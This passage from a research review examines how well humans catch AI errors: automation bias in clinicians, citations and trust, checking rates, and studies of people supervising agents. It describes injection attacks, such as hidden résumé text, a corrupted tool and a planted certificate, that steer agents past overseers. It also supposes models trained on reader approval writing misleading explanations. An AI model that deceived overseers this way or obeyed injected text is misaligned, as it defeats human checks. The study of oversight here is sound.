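The radiologists saw only a rating, and an explanation might have helped them notice that it was wrong. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this idea with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. When diagnosing patients with respiratory failure, the clinicians were about 73% accurate without AI. A reasonably accurate AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when heatmaps on the X-rays showed which areas had influenced the model.

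The team had also trained some models to be biased, including one that predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or older. The biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, and the heatmaps did not help them recover, even though they highlighted the patient's bones instead of the lungs. In some ways this was a favorable test of explanations, because the heatmap exposed the fault. An agent that follows an injected instruction and then cites a genuine certificate gives the buyer no such clue. But a heatmap is harder to interpret than a sentence, and Jabbour noted that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates about the model.

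*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* tested something closer to a reasoning trace. Physicians diagnosed a case, tried again after seeing a language model's answer, and tried a third time after seeing its reasoning. When the model's answer was biased, their second diagnosis often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce this effect. The physicians also tended to rate biased answers neutrally or negatively, so some seem to have sensed a problem. The estimates are very imprecise, with one confidence interval running from 7 to 6,921. They also group unchanged diagnoses with worse ones, even though an unchanged diagnosis can mean that the physician rightly ignored bad advice.

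Another possible safeguard is to teach people how AI systems fail. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

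Physicians in the group with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those in the group with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These scores average all six cases, but only three recommendations contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three cases, the errors lowered scores on the affected cases by about 23 points before adjustment. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

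The course did not fully protect the physicians in this trial. The trial can't show whether the course helped because, as Sánchez notes, it had no comparison group of untrained physicians.

Doctors can also underuse good advice. In an earlier trial with 50 physicians, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult cases, compared with 74% for those without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone. Sánchez suggests that AI helps more in screening because its output is easier to check. A radiologist can check a marked spot on an image by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. The trial did not test this explanation, but the explanation fits a finding cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to verify.

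If that is right, citations should help because they can replace a hard question with an easier one. Instead of judging whether a valve is safe, the buyer can check whether its certificate shows 16 bar. The same shortcut lets the planted certificate mislead the buyer, because it shows the expected figure.

### Citations and reported trust

Unlike the medical experiments, *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested citations. The researchers recruited 303 people online in March 2024. Each participant asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences. Answers came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. Each citation was a small number that showed a web address when the participant hovered over it. Some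 participants saw valid citations, and others saw random ones taken from other people's questions.

A page could count as "valid" here without supporting the answer. A program searched Google for pages related to the finished answer and attached the top results, so every citation was a post-rationalization.

Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, Ding and colleagues estimated that citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and that trust was 0.27 points lower when the citations were random rather than valid. Random citations therefore still seemed to raise trust by about 0.13 points.

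Much of the penalty for random citations may come from chance differences between the people in the two groups. Participants could discover that a citation was random only by moving the mouse over it, and they did this for only about one answer in ten. To lower the average across all answers by 0.27 points, each of these looks would have had to lower trust by about 2.7 points. But when participants looked at random citations, they still gave the answers an average of 7.55, only about 0.6 points below the averages for cited answers, and their trust in later answers did not fall significantly. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes its estimates look more precise than they are.

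In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 participants broadly representative of US adults. The experiment used the answers that Google's AI search gave to nine questions about public affairs, such as whether stricter gun control would lead to more or less crime. One group of 814 people saw these answers without links, and another group of 785 saw them with clickable links. Both groups rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer seemed on a seven-point scale.

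Links raised the combined trust score by 0.09 points and willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.12 points. The effect on trust was larger among people without a college degree and people who had not worked in technology.

For seven of the nine questions, Li and Aral also made a version of the answer in which they replaced one link with a broken link (five questions) or a link to an irrelevant page (two questions). Participants who saw a bad link rated the answer 0.02 points lower than those who saw only good links, but the difference was not significant. Links therefore raised trust about as much when one was bad as when all were valid. The answer's other links still worked, however, so the result may not apply to an answer whose sources are all invented.

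Li and Aral left out the other two questions because Google's answers to them were faulty. Its answer about government policies to fight inflation included increasing government spending and cutting taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article titled "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Inflation was one of only three topics on which links significantly raised trust. This is a single example, but it is close to the case that matters most for oversight, because people who saw the links trusted a wrong answer more than people who did not, even though the title of a cited source was a clue to the mistake.

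The effects on trust were small in both experiments, and no participant had to make a decision that depended on an answer. More trust is welcome if it is limited to good answers, but Ding and colleagues did not vary the accuracy of the answers, so their results can't show whether citations led people to accept more wrong ones.

### How often people look at sources

In Ding and colleagues' experiment, participants looked at a citation for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or 9.77%. A look meant only that the mouse had passed over the citation number and revealed the address, so some looks may have been accidental, and the share of answers for which anyone read a source was presumably lower. Of the 101 participants shown five citations, 59 looked at least once, compared with 24 of the 96 shown one, but having more citations also makes accidental looks more likely.

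Participants looked at citations about as often at the end of the ten questions as at the start. More than half of those shown citations never looked at any.

Participants who looked at a citation tended to trust the answer less. Ding and colleagues describe this as a decrease in trust when participants checked, but it is only a correlation. Checking may have made participants doubt the answer, or they may have checked because they already doubted it. The second explanation better fits the theory behind the experiment, which defines trust as a willingness to stop monitoring, as when a car owner leaves a trusted mechanic to work unsupervised. The correlation also doesn't show that participants found faults when they checked, since most of the answers they looked at may have been correct.

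Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, observed 12 undergraduates using nine commercial systems, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. They asked the students to study each answer and evaluate its accuracy, without mentioning the references. This task is closer to an overseer's than rating trust is. ChatGPT's references received the most attention, with students hovering over them about 22% of the time and clicking on them about 12% of the time. Both rates were below 25% for every system, yet satisfaction was mostly above 4 on a five-point scale.

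Twelve students are too few for a precise estimate, and the questions may have given them little reason to click the citations. One question was why leaves change color in the fall, which many people could judge from prior knowledge. The interfaces also differed from the one Ding and colleagues built, so the rates are only loosely comparable. Still, asking people to evaluate accuracy evidently did not make them open most of the sources.

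Li and Aral measured attention less directly. People who saw links spent about six seconds longer on each page and made 0.33 more clicks than people who saw the same AI answers without links. The difference in clicks can't be converted into a checking rate because the count includes clicks on the rating questions. Some groups without links also differed from each other by more than 0.33 clicks. People spent most of the extra time on the first three answers. Li and Aral suspected that people might notice a bad link in the first answer, when they were paying the most attention, but found no sign of this.

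Data from real use would be better than any of these experiments. Li and Aral point out that only search companies can run such tests on their own users, and they think the companies are unlikely to publish the results.

### How checking affects detection

An overseer who checks only some decisions will still reject some of the others, because they look suspicious or happen to conflict with something the overseer knows. The overall detection rate is therefore a weighted average:

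detection = v·h + (1 − v)·u

Here v is the share of cases the overseer checks, h is the detection rate with checking, and u is the detection rate without it. Suppose h is 0.90 and u is 0.20, which are illustrative values and do not come from a study. If the buyer checks 10% of cases, detection is 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.20, or 27%, and two thirds of these catches come from cases the buyer did not check. Checking 25% of cases raises detection to 37.5%. To catch 80% of corrupted purchases, as Ines does, the buyer would have to check about 86% of cases.

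The same formula gives the false-alarm rate. Suppose the buyer also rejects 20% of the sound purchases they don't check, by guessing, and 5% of the sound purchases they do check.

| Cases checked | Corrupted purchases rejected | Sound purchases rejected | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 0.0 |
| 10% | 27% | 18.5% | 0.3 |
| 25% | 37.5% | 16.3% | 0.7 |
| All | 90% | 5% | 2.9 |

Even a buyer who is excellent at judging sources thus performs little better than chance when checking one purchase in ten.

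All this assumes that the source reveals the fault. If the source is a planted certificate, reading it might not make the buyer any more likely to reject the purchase. In that case h equals u, and detection stays at 20% however many cases the buyer checks. If the planted certificate looks exactly like a genuine one, a buyer who rejects 5% of sound purchases after checking will also reject only 5% of purchases with planted certificates. Checking every purchase would then lower detection from 20% to 5%.

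The formula also assumes that people are as likely to check corrupted cases as any others. If doubt leads people to check, they might check clumsy fabrications more often. If the buyer checks 10% of all purchases but 30% of the corrupted ones, detection is 41% instead of 27%. A planted page that looks more convincing than the average source has the opposite effect. If the buyer checks only 2% of corrupted purchases, detection is about 21%, even if a check would have exposed the fault.

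Citations could also lower u, the detection rate without checking. A buyer who sees a row of links might rely on them and question the recommendation less. If the buyer detects 20% of corrupted purchases without citations, and checks 10% of purchases when there are citations, then citations make detection worse once u falls below about 12%. If u is 10%, for example, detection is 18%. Ding and colleagues found that citations raise trust, as did Li and Aral, which makes such a fall plausible, but neither team measured how often people reject wrong answers. Someone who checks half of all cases would still gain from citations even if u fell to zero, because the checks alone would bring detection to 45%.

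### Would paid reviewers check more?

Ding and colleagues paid participants two dollars for a task that took a median of 17 minutes, and participants lost nothing if they trusted a wrong answer. An employee who approves valve purchases has more reason to open the certificate, and probably knows what a genuine one looks like. Dratsch thinks people are less prone to automation bias if they feel accountable for their decisions, according to RSNA, a society of radiologists.

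Legal pressure may have a similar effect. Sánchez cites a September 2026 article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service, has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. The article recommends that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected an AI system's advice, giving a reason other than the advice itself. Under such a rule, a buyer would have to write down what the certificate showed, which is difficult without opening it.

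But professionals also miss errors when the consequences are real. *Black Box Warning* mentions a study of computer-read electrocardiograms that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and unnecessary drug treatment followed in 10%. They did better than the inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment, as one might expect if accountability helps, but the tasks are too different for a fair comparison. Editors and peer reviewers also have reputations to protect, yet they let through about 85% of the fabricated references that Zhao and colleagues followed.

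Paid reviewers may also have far more to check. At two minutes per link, the 113 links in an average report from Gemini's research agent would take almost four hours. If one link is bad, a reviewer who opens 11 at random has about a 10% chance of opening it. The work is also discouraging if faults are rare. When 20 purchases in 1,000 are corrupted, a reviewer who picks at random will check, on average, 49 sound ones for each corrupted one. Sánchez notes that people become less vigilant with fatigue, interruptions and heavy workloads.

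Regular use of AI might also make people worse at noticing problems without it. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centers who began using AI to find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In procedures without AI, the share of patients in whom they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% in the three months before the change to 22.4% in the three months after. The study was not randomized, so differences in patients or season might explain the drop. If it reflects a loss of vigilance, a reviewer's u could also fall over time.

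Even a diligent reviewer cannot easily tell how often a system fails, because reviewers see one case at a time. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. In that evaluation, the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Staff had seen the alerts every day without recognizing how poor the model was. To measure its own v, h and u, an organization would have to record which sources its reviewers open and occasionally give them a decision it knows is wrong.

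Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that human overseers can remain aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, which the article calls automation bias. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and for some systems to August 2, 2028. Awareness may not be enough, since the physicians in Pakistan had taken a course on evaluating AI output critically and still followed planted errors. Article 14 does not set a minimum share of wrong outputs that overseers must catch.

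## Do citations help people reject wrong conclusions?

Citations raise trust slightly, and people seldom open them, but these findings don't show whether citations help people reject wrong answers. To test that, researchers have to include answers they know are wrong, vary the evidence shown with those answers, and record what people decide.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers to each judge whether 20 claims were true. Half were false, and other crowdworkers had written the claims to fool readers. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. The participants were split into five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims. The other four also saw, respectively, ten relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia, a short explanation in which GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT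 model, called the claim true or false, both the paragraphs and the explanation, or two explanations that argued opposite sides.

On average, the explanations worked about as well as the paragraphs and took far less time. People with an explanation were right 74% of the time and needed about one minute per claim. People with the paragraphs were right 73% of the time and needed two and a half minutes. People with only the claims were right 59% of the time. But ChatGPT judged only 78% of the claims correctly, and people with an explanation did badly on the claims it got wrong.

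| Shown with the claim | Right when ChatGPT was right | Right when ChatGPT was wrong | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Both | 87% | 43% | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Two opposing explanations | 73% | 56% | 0.76 | 0.23 |

Here a hit is a right answer on a claim ChatGPT got wrong, and a false alarm is a wrong answer on a claim it got right. A higher c means people were more inclined to side with ChatGPT. Both measures are approximate because they come from group averages. Only the groups with an explanation or both saw ChatGPT's verdict.

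The explanation made people better at telling ChatGPT's right verdicts from its wrong ones (d' was 0.74 with it and 0.25 without), but it also made them much more willing to accept a verdict. As a result, they rejected only 35% of the wrong verdicts, while people who saw only the claims judged 49% of the same claims correctly.

The group that saw both the explanations and the paragraphs was most like an agent's overseer, because its explanations cited the paragraphs shown with them. They took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they evidently read the paragraphs, but they were right on only 43% of the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, compared with 54% for people who had the paragraphs alone. Their d' was about the same, so the explanation seems mainly to have made them more willing to agree with ChatGPT. With 16 people per group, these differences are uncertain, and Si and colleagues could not show that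 adding paragraphs to an explanation helped.

People who rejected a wrong explanation had often found something that contradicted it. Those who had only the explanation relied on its inconsistencies about 41% of the time. For example, ChatGPT said a claim about the death and burial of the American judge Charles Evans Hughes was false, then gave details that confirmed the claim. Those who also had the paragraphs relied on the paragraphs about 64% of the time.

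### Links that could contradict the answer

The crowdworkers had the paragraphs in front of them, whereas users of commercial products usually get links they have to open. In the second study of *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested such links by asking 308 American adults eight trivia questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. In a pilot, fewer than half of people had answered each question correctly. Theta, a fictional AI system, answered half of the questions correctly and the other half incorrectly. Its answers came alone, with a one-paragraph explanation, with three links, or with both.

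| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

An explanation increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources alone increased agreement with right answers by 6 points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10, so people became better at telling the two apart. When people saw sources with an explanation, they agreed with wrong answers almost as often as when they saw neither.

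The negative values of d' occur because the wrong answers to the chosen questions tended to seem more plausible than the right ones. But even the best value, 0.15, is close to what guessing would produce. When shown sources without an explanation, people still accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers. They were also more confident in their final answers to these questions than people who saw no sources (5.43 against 4.92 on a seven-point scale), although most of their answers were wrong.

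Participants clicked on at least one source in 22% to 28% of cases, and 189 of the 308 never clicked on any. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not click. These two percentages are measured values for detection with checking (h) and without it (u). At a checking rate of 25%, overall detection was about 27%, while people without sources rejected 19.5% of wrong answers.

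There was no sign that links made people who did not click them less vigilant. Clicking also seems to explain less than half of the 8-point improvement. It added about 3 points if it caused the whole difference between people who clicked and people who did not. Chance may account for some of the rest, and seeing the link addresses may have prompted a few people to reconsider.

An h of 37.0% is low for people who had opened a source. Some may have opened only one of the three links or skimmed the page. A reader of a page on Brazil's population can answer the question only by also finding the continent's total and comparing the two. People chose whether to click, so the difference between 37.0% and 24.2% may reflect who clicked as well as what they read.

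The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which matters for interpreting the result. Kim and colleagues got them by asking the AI search engine Perplexity why Theta's answer was correct, even when the answer was wrong, but Perplexity returned ordinary web pages by people who had no stake in the question. A wrong answer could therefore come with a link to a page that contradicted it, and 45 participants wrote that they had overruled Theta because of such a conflict. Kim and colleagues warn that broken or worthless links would presumably not help and might make an answer look more trustworthy.

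Two other experiments are consistent with these findings. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports that citing the steps of a data analysis made correct claims seem more accurate to people and incorrect claims seem less accurate. In *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), people visited few pages, and they answered health questions correctly less often when an AI overview contained a wrong answer.

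### Physicians who found a citation convincing

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied professionals working in their own field. They gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. A physician first answered alone, then saw the answer of an AI system called CORA and the passages it cited from clinical guidelines and a textbook. The physician then rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, regardless of whether the answer seemed right, and finally kept or changed the original answer.

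Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 of their errors and abandoned 23 correct answers. To see how well they judged CORA's advice, Chanda and colleagues used two rates:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to CORA's right answer / all cases where the physician was first wrong and CORA was right

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept / all cases where the physician was first right and CORA was wrong

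Ideally, physicians would adopt all of CORA's correct advice and resist all of its wrong advice. A physician who always copied CORA would do only the first, and one who never changed an answer would do only the second. The physicians adopted correct advice in 110 of 171 cases (64.3%) and resisted wrong advice in 31 of 48 (64.6%), so they were not deferring blindly. However, these rates differed greatly depending on what physicians thought of the citations.

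| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted correct advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supported CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The 92.0% figure overstates how well physicians recognized wrong advice, because those who saw no support also refused correct advice in 33 of 50 cases. If resisting wrong advice counts as a hit and refusing correct advice as a false alarm, c (response bias) was about −0.9 without apparent support and 0.6 with it, so most of the change was in how readily physicians rejected advice. Their d' (ability to tell wrong advice from correct advice) was also lower with apparent support, at roughly 0.3 compared with 1.0. This estimate is uncertain because the hits come from cases where physicians were initially right and the false alarms from cases where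 they were initially wrong.

In this experiment, it was sensible to trust citations that looked supportive. When either CORA or the physician was right and the other wrong, and a citation looked supportive, CORA was right in 121 of 144 cases (84%). A physician who copied all of CORA's answers would have been right 87.5% of the time, more often than the physicians were with CORA's help. But this policy depends on errors being unintentional. Someone who plants a source can make it look supportive, and past experience of honest errors would then mislead the overseer.

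The study does not show that citations that appeared supportive caused physicians to give up correct answers, because Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign supportive and unsupportive citations. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer persuasive may have rated its citations more generously. A hard question could also make a weak passage look supportive and leave physicians less sure of their first answer.

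The samples are also small. The 34.8% is based on 23 decisions, with a 95% confidence interval of 17.2% to 52.6%, and the 92.0% is based on 25, with an interval of 79.2% to 100%. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size is uncertain. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the experiment can't show whether citations made physicians more or less likely to resist wrong answers. Some physicians may have corrected themselves simply because they had a second chance to answer.

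The choice of questions favored citations. Chanda and colleagues used only the 45.5% of the original collection for which CORA judged that it had found enough evidence. CORA's citations may be less helpful on the remaining questions.

### What separates the two results

Sources made people agree less with Theta's wrong answers, while physicians agreed more with CORA's wrong answers when a citation seemed to support them. These results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Kim and colleagues compared answers with and without sources, regardless of how people judged the sources. Chanda and colleagues showed everyone citations and compared cases by whether the physicians thought the citations supported the answer. Someone who opened one of Theta's links and found a contradiction would fall in the same group as the physicians who saw no support, who resisted 92.0% of wrong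 advice.

The value of a citation therefore depends on how often wrong decisions come with citations that seem to support them. If a share s of sound decisions and a share w of wrong decisions have such citations, an overseer who sees them should multiply the odds that the decision is sound by s/w.

CORA's results give a rough example of citations that were informative but still seemed to support nearly half of the wrong answers. Three physicians rated the citations for each of 192 questions. A majority saw support for about 143 of CORA's 168 right answers (85%) and 11 of its 24 wrong ones (46%), so s/w was about 1.9. Before anyone looked at the citations, the odds that an answer was right were 7 to 1. They rose to 13 to 1 if a majority saw support and fell to about 2 to 1 if not.

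Let s be the probability that a citation appears to support a correct conclusion, and w the probability that it appears to support a wrong one. If w is close to zero, apparent support is almost conclusive evidence that the conclusion is correct. If w equals s, apparent support is no evidence either way. If w is greater than s, as could happen when attackers write pages to match their claims exactly, apparent support should make the overseer slightly more suspicious. An overseer can't see w for a single decision. People may learn how much to trust citations by seeing ordinary errors, for which w is fairly low, and then trust citations just as much where w is high.

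Independence between the source and the error keeps w low. Theta's wrong answers and the pages it linked to had different origins, so a page could show that an answer was wrong. Explanations can also reveal errors by accident. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people agreed with those answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. A model that avoids such contradictions may therefore be harder to catch when it is wrong.

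A source can fail to be independent in two ways. It may contain the error, as the planted certificate does, or it may be accurate but so close to the topic that the reader misreads it the same way the model does. Chanda and colleagues suspect the second problem misled their physicians, who saw passages that were about the right disease or drug but did not establish the answer. They add that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer. That is reasonable for guidelines and a textbook, if these are correct, but a planted page can support a wrong answer.

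People do not always check an answer against an independent source. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), some participants checked a chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot, and participants treated one agreeing source as enough.

### Which of the four purchases people have faced

The Theta experiment most closely resembles the valve purchase in which the agent misread a certificate. A buyer who opens the certificate would see that it lists 10 bar instead of the 16 the agent reported, or that it covers a different valve, so the citation should help. The effect may be modest, because few people opened Theta's links and many who did kept the wrong answer. If the mismatch is subtle, such as a certificate for another version of the same valve, the buyer's situation is more like that of the physicians who saw support for a wrong answer.

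The missing certificate ought to be the easiest to reject, but the evidence doesn't show whether people would reject it. The experiments on broken and random citations measured trust rather than decisions, and all of Theta's links led to real pages.

None of the three decision experiments included a planted page. Their material came from Wikipedia, ordinary websites, clinical guidelines and a textbook. The closest comparison is the 23 decisions in which a citation seemed to support CORA's wrong answer, and they suggest that people often accept the wrong answer in such cases. But a more careful physician might have noticed that the passage did not establish the answer, whereas a buyer who reads the planted certificate more carefully will only find that it matches the claim.

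In the purchase with the injected instruction, the genuine certificate would look just as good if the agent had chosen honestly, so s equals w and the citation can't help the buyer. Researchers have tested people with hijacked agents, but they didn't compare agents that cite sources with agents that don't.

### People who oversee acting agents

Li, Dai and colleagues (*Are You Sure?*, 2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks to do with agents that the researchers had set up to be hijacked. In one task, hidden text in a résumé changed the agent's ranking of job candidates. In another, a corrupted tool made the agent overstate a competitor's price so that it would recommend a particular transport company, much as the supplier's hidden text influenced the choice of valve.

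Afterward, the researchers asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. Among people who had seen only a disclaimer at the start, 8.6% noticed. Across the whole study, 2.7% of participants correctly described the attack. People with technical expertise did no better than the others. Among those who saw only the disclaimer, 6.8% of people with technical expertise noticed, compared with 9.6% of people without it.

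People caught far more faults in an experiment where the faults were visible. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, an AI model let routine actions through and referred the rest to the person. A third group set rules in advance for categories such as spending and deleting.

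| Study | What the overseer had | Faults caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Disclaimer at the start | 8.6% | not measured |
| Li and colleagues | Reminder with every reply | 20.0% | not measured |
| Li and colleagues | Alert that interrupted the task | 25.0% | not measured |
| Yan | Approval of every action | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Yan | Approval after review by an AI model | 53.9% | 3.1% |
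| Yan | Rules set in advance | 39.6% | low |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because the first study counted a fault as caught if the person noticed something, and the second if the agent did not carry out the action. Every task that Li and colleagues set contained an attack, so there is no false-alarm rate, and the alert may have led some people to report a problem they had not seen. The difference between the two studies still makes sense, because a person can recognize an unrequested lounge pass from a description of the purchase, without any source, while a manipulated ranking of candidates looks like any other ranking.

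The rates in Yan's experiment also combine people who didn't notice an excessive action with people who noticed it and were willing to allow it. When people had to approve every action, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travelers might welcome. Only 21% let it post publicly that the user was traveling. The people who set rules in advance caught the fewest faults, mainly because they told the agent to ask them and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions it asked about.

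An overseer can also stop a bad action without recognizing what is wrong. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, showed 22 people web pages with 16 kinds of manipulative design. Each person did half of the tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing the other half. People avoided the manipulation more often when supervising for 10 of the 16 designs, less often for two, and equally often for four. For preselected options that worked against the user, they avoided it 80% of the time when supervising and 33% when alone. For hidden information, they avoided it 33% of the time when supervising and 20% when alone.

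Yet people reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks where they supervised an agent, compared with 59% of the tasks they did themselves. They often stopped the agent because it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. All 16 tasks involved manipulation, so Tang and colleagues could not measure how often people would stop an agent that was behaving properly.

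Active checking can also fail if it doesn't test for the actual fault. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people wrote short programs with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automatic checks, which the researchers had said covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). The rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first programs did. When participants missed the defect and rated their confidence, they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

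Like the genuine certificate in the purchase with the injected instruction, the passed checks are real evidence that has no bearing on the fault. In 65 of the 71 cases, people went beyond the required checks, such as by testing an example or asking the agent to review its own code. But a relevant test or question produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35 cases. One program ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example did not expose this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero. People still missed the defect in 5 of the 35 cases, even with the revealing evidence on the screen.

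## Explanations written to mislead the reader

Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves, which revealed that the answer was wrong. An honest explanation of a wrong answer often contains such a clue, because it describes the mistaken reasoning. For example, if an agent misreads a certificate and writes that a valve is suitable because it passed at 10 bar, a buyer who needs 16 bar can see the error without opening the certificate.

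The clue disappears if the explanation is written to make the answer convincing. An attacker who wants the purchase to go through would leave out the 10 bar figure. Training can have the same effect without an attacker. If a model earns more reward when readers approve of its answers, it will tend to stop writing explanations that expose its mistakes, because they earn less. In both cases, wrong decisions more often come with explanations that seem to support them.

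Product design may also contribute to misleading explanations. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable AI*, argue that research on explaining AI systems to people creates ideal conditions for deceptive explanations.

### False verdicts with reasons

The simplest test is to give people a false verdict with and without an explanation. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 589 Americans, who each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system called the headline true or false, and participants could revise their rating. About half of the verdicts were wrong. One group saw only the verdicts, and the other also saw a short explanation by GPT-3, an early language model.

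In an earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), wrong verdicts without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. Most of the harm therefore came from the verdict, and the explanation increased that harm by almost half.

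Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones. Danry and colleagues suggest this may be because false explanations are more novel or emotional. The rating scale could also explain the difference, because someone who already rates a true headline 4 can move only one point toward the truth but three points away from it.

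Some explanations were logically invalid: the conclusion would not follow even if everything in the explanation were true. In the valve purchase, an invalid explanation would be "This valve is safe at 16 bar because the supplier's other valves passed at 16 bar." Invalid explanations lowered belief in false headlines by 0.35 points compared with valid ones, roughly as much as explanations had added on average. For true headlines, the effect was similar in size (0.31) but not statistically significant.

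This is encouraging, because readers can judge whether a conclusion follows without looking anything up. But doing so only helps them spot explanations with faulty logic. If the explanation is "This valve is safe at 16 bar because it passed a test at 16 bar" and the valve never passed that test, the logic is still sound, so the buyer has to check the premise.

Scoring well on a test of reflective thinking did not significantly protect people from the false verdicts, with or without explanations. People who said they knew more about a topic believed false headlines slightly more when the headlines came with a deceptive explanation. However, self-rated knowledge is a poor measure of actual knowledge, and participants rated their knowledge after rating the headline.

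### The trust miscalibration gap

Danry's team did not vary the kind of evidence in an explanation. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, did. They imagine an attacker who cannot change an AI system's answer but can change the explanation, for example through software that sits between the model and the user. To measure the attacker's success, they define the trust miscalibration gap:

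gap = average trust when the answer is wrong − average trust when the answer is right

The name is slightly misleading, because even a gap of zero is bad. It means people trust wrong answers as much as right ones. A strongly negative gap means people notice something is wrong, and a positive gap means they trust wrong answers more than right ones.

The 205 participants each received 40 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as medicine, law and mathematics. For 10 questions, the AI gave the right answer with a valid explanation. For the other 30, it gave a wrong answer with an explanation in the same style. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said whether the rating came mainly from the explanation, their own confidence in the answer, or their attitude to AI.

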